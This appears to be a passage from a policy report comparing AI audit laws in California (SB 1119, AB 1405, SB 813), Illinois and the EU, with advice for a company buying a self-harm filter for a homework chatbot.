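The auditors examined many individual cases. Zornetta considers this a weakness because case reviews show less about whether a platform has reliable systems. Examining cases is the more promising method for someone buying a filter, but auditors can check whether a moderation decision followed the required procedure without checking whether the decision was right.

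### California's audits of companion chatbots

California's SB 1119 is closer to the homework company's concerns. It is called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. The governor approved it on September 10, 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). It applies to companion chatbots, which existing California law defines as AI systems that respond in a human-like way, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations.

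A homework chatbot might fit that definition if it remembers students and chats about their lives. Universities are exempt when they offer a chatbot solely for educational use, but the law doesn't similarly exempt companies that serve schools. The homework company should get legal advice on this before it launches in California.

Under the final text, published by CalMatters (2026), most of the safety duties begin on July 1, 2027. Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, an operator has to assess its risks to children. If the operator tested the chatbot only on public benchmarks, it has to justify doing no other tests. This is sensible because the chatbot's filter may have trained on those benchmarks. An operator that lets children use its chatbot also needs a crisis protocol that refers them to a suicide hotline or similar service. It must take "reasonable measures" to stop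 the chatbot from doing many things, including encouraging self-harm, but the law sets no minimum for how often those measures have to work.

An operator needs its first audit by January 1, 2029, or before it first releases a companion chatbot, whichever is later. After that it needs one every two years, and an extra one before any substantial change that its own assessment finds would increase the risk to children. Until 2032, operators with less than $500 million in revenue the previous year, probably including the homework company, are exempt from the audits but not from the safety duties.

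The auditor must report whether the operator has policies and practices that comply with the law, and whether it follows them. The report must also describe the operator's safeguards, "including documentation of the testing that was performed" to see whether they work. This description is the most useful part for anyone interested in a filter. But the law doesn't require the auditor to run its own test. It gives the auditor access to the necessary documents but has no provision on access to the filter or its scores. Operators may also require auditors to read documents on the operator's premises and may restrict note-taking.

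SB 1119 is easy to misread because it contains two versions of the audit rules. The longer version requires the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury and to describe the audit's methodology. The shorter version requires neither. It replaces the longer one if AB 1405, a separate law on AI auditors, takes effect by January 1, 2027. California has already enacted AB 1405, and most of the state's laws take effect on the January 1 after signing. The shorter version should therefore apply, although the official summary of SB 1119 still mentions perjury.

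Few people will see the full reports. The operator has to send the state's Attorney General a summary within 30 business days of receiving the audit, and post a "high-level summary" on its website within 90 days. *A Victory for Children*, a press release from Senator Steve Padilla's office, says that operators will submit audit findings to the Attorney General, but they have to submit only the summary unless the Attorney General demands the full report "for cause." Even then, the operator may redact trade secrets and personal details, and the Attorney General's copy is confidential. The audit rules don't appear to stop an operator from showing its own copy to a business customer.

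### Objections to SB 1119

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) records the objections to a June version of the bill. That version would have required yearly audits under rules written by the Attorney General, who would have received the full reports.

A business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the audits burdensome and ineffective, and said that audits in Europe were expensive and never stopped. TechNet, a technology trade group, argued that outside audits expose confidential information and don't necessarily make products safer than good internal testing does. American Innovators Network, which represents startups, said the costs would fall disproportionately on small companies.

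The European record partly supports the Chamber. The first DSA audits reveal little about whether moderation works, which is a fair complaint given their cost. But "ineffective" goes too far, because the audits found that Zalando had published wrong figures and that LinkedIn couldn't support its own. TechNet is right that an audit doesn't guarantee a safer product, but it compares audits with *robust* internal testing, and parents can't tell which companies do that without outside checks. The startups' objection is the strongest, because a small company may need almost as many labeled messages as a large one to measure the same error rate.

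Child-safety groups mostly wanted a stronger bill. Children Now and Encode supported it but asked lawmakers to strengthen it. Parent Collective and the Children's Advocacy Institute offered to support the bill if it adopted parts of a New York bill, and the committee suggested this would help prohibit simulated intimacy, affection and friendship. Oakland Privacy wanted the protections to cover adults too. Like industry, it also asked for audits every two years instead of every year.

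The final law was a compromise. It requires reasonable measures to stop chatbots from expressing romantic interest in children or encouraging them to rely on a chatbot for emotional support. On audits, industry got more of what it wanted, including the two-year cycle, the exemption for smaller companies and no automatic delivery of full reports to the Attorney General. Lawmakers also dropped plans for a yearly public report on the audits and researcher access to anonymized audit data. Both omissions are a pity, because researchers could have compared results across companies, which no single customer can do.

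### California's rules for auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about auditors the day before he approved SB 1119. Neither of the two requires any company to have an audit, although Fox-Sowell (2026), in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, refers to California's "new audit requirements."

AB 1405 regulates people who audit AI systems for compliance with state law. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires the state to open a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may sell or conduct these audits. They can't evaluate controls that they helped to design, so an assessor couldn't repair a system and then certify it, as happens in some private schemes. They also can't negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. Accountants who follow their profession's standards count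 as meeting the independence rules.

Registered auditors will have to report what they couldn't examine, including any important gaps in their access. Customers would find this very useful, but the report goes to the audited company, not to the public. The registry will publish each auditor's procedures and the basis for any claims about their accuracy or reliability. Registration isn't a state endorsement, but from 2029 the homework company could use these entries to compare auditors, even for a voluntary filter test that the law doesn't cover.

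Operators may get their first SB 1119 audits in 2028, possibly before the registry opens. AB 1405's independence rules apply only to registered auditors, so they might not cover those first audits. SB 1119 would still require an "independent third-party auditor," but the shorter version of its audit rules doesn't define independence.

SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme in which the state approves "independent verification organizations" to assess AI risks. The chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state until January 1, 2028, to write the criteria for approving them. Applicants must propose the benchmarks and methods they would use, and approved organizations must send the state a yearly summary of those methods. A company in court over harm caused by its AI can cite an audit that followed a standard identified under the law, but the audit doesn't settle the case.

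Under an earlier version of the bill, a state commission would have written an "advanced safety standard" with criteria for the efficacy and reliability of AI systems, according to a summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Those criteria could have covered a filter's miss rate. The final law has no such standard, so a buyer will have to check what each approved organization measures.

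### Illinois and the developers of frontier models

On July 6, 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of AI models, a step California had not taken (DLA Piper, 2026). The law covers "large frontier developers," companies that build the most advanced models and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Yearly audits start on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

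Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and whether its internal controls are adequate for compliance. The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents.

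These audits will mainly cover each developer's plan for managing catastrophic risks. Such plans aren't meant to address a chatbot's reply to one suicidal student, however terrible the result. Several companies that sell models or filters to businesses will probably have to undergo the audits, but the homework company shouldn't expect them to measure how many self-harm messages a filter misses.

Illinois requires more disclosure of audit results than California does. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, developers must publish a summary and a redacted audit report within 30 days and send both to state authorities.

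### What a business customer can take from these audits

As of December 2026, only the European audits are under way. Illinois and California have passed their laws, but most of the duties haven't begun, and California still has to write its criteria for verification organizations and build its registry. A vendor that advertises an SB 1119 audit today may have had a useful private assessment, but it can't have used a registered auditor, because the registry doesn't exist yet.

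| Regime and timing | Audited party | Criteria | Performance testing | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act: audits under way | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million EU users | The Act's duties and voluntary codes | Mostly checks of the platform's own figures in the first round | Public version of the report |
| California SB 1119: first audits due by 2029 | Operators of companion chatbots that allow children; smaller operators exempt until 2032 | The law's child-safety duties | Auditor documents tests of the safeguards but needn't run any | Summary online; full report only to the Attorney General, for cause |
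| California AB 1405: registry due by 2029 | Any company that needs an AI audit under another state law | Independence, competence and reporting rules for auditors | Depends on the other law | Auditors' details, not their reports |
| California SB 813: criteria due by 2028 | Volunteers | Methods chosen by each approved organization | Possible but not required | Methods reported to the state; no duty to publish results |
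| Illinois act: audits start in 2028 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | The act's duties, including plans for catastrophic risks | Compliance and internal controls; no required filter error rate | Summary and redacted report |

Suppose in 2029 the homework company's vendor also runs a large companion chatbot and has posted a summary of its SB 1119 audit. According to the summary, the vendor has a crisis protocol and follows it. The company can reasonably infer that an auditor read the protocol and found records of its use, but it can't infer a detection rate. The audited chatbot may not even use the filter the vendor sells.

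Before signing a contract, the company should ask for the full report, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary, and read the description of testing first. If that section includes a proper test report, the company can judge it like any other, but it learns little about the filter from a bare statement that the vendor "conducted testing." It should then read the limitations, where an auditor who never saw the filter's scores ought to say so.

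Given LinkedIn's failure, the company can also ask the vendor to trace one advertised figure back to the original records, showing each step and who carried it out. It can also compare different accounts of the same thing, as researchers did with X's report and the EU database. If the vendor's audit summary and marketing give different numbers of blocked messages, someone should explain the difference.

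If the homework company itself becomes subject to SB 1119's audits, the clinical test of its self-harm filter won't be enough, because the audit also covers matters such as parental controls and advertising. But the auditor will have to document how the company tested its safeguards, and a labeled test with published error rates would be much better evidence than most companies are likely to have.
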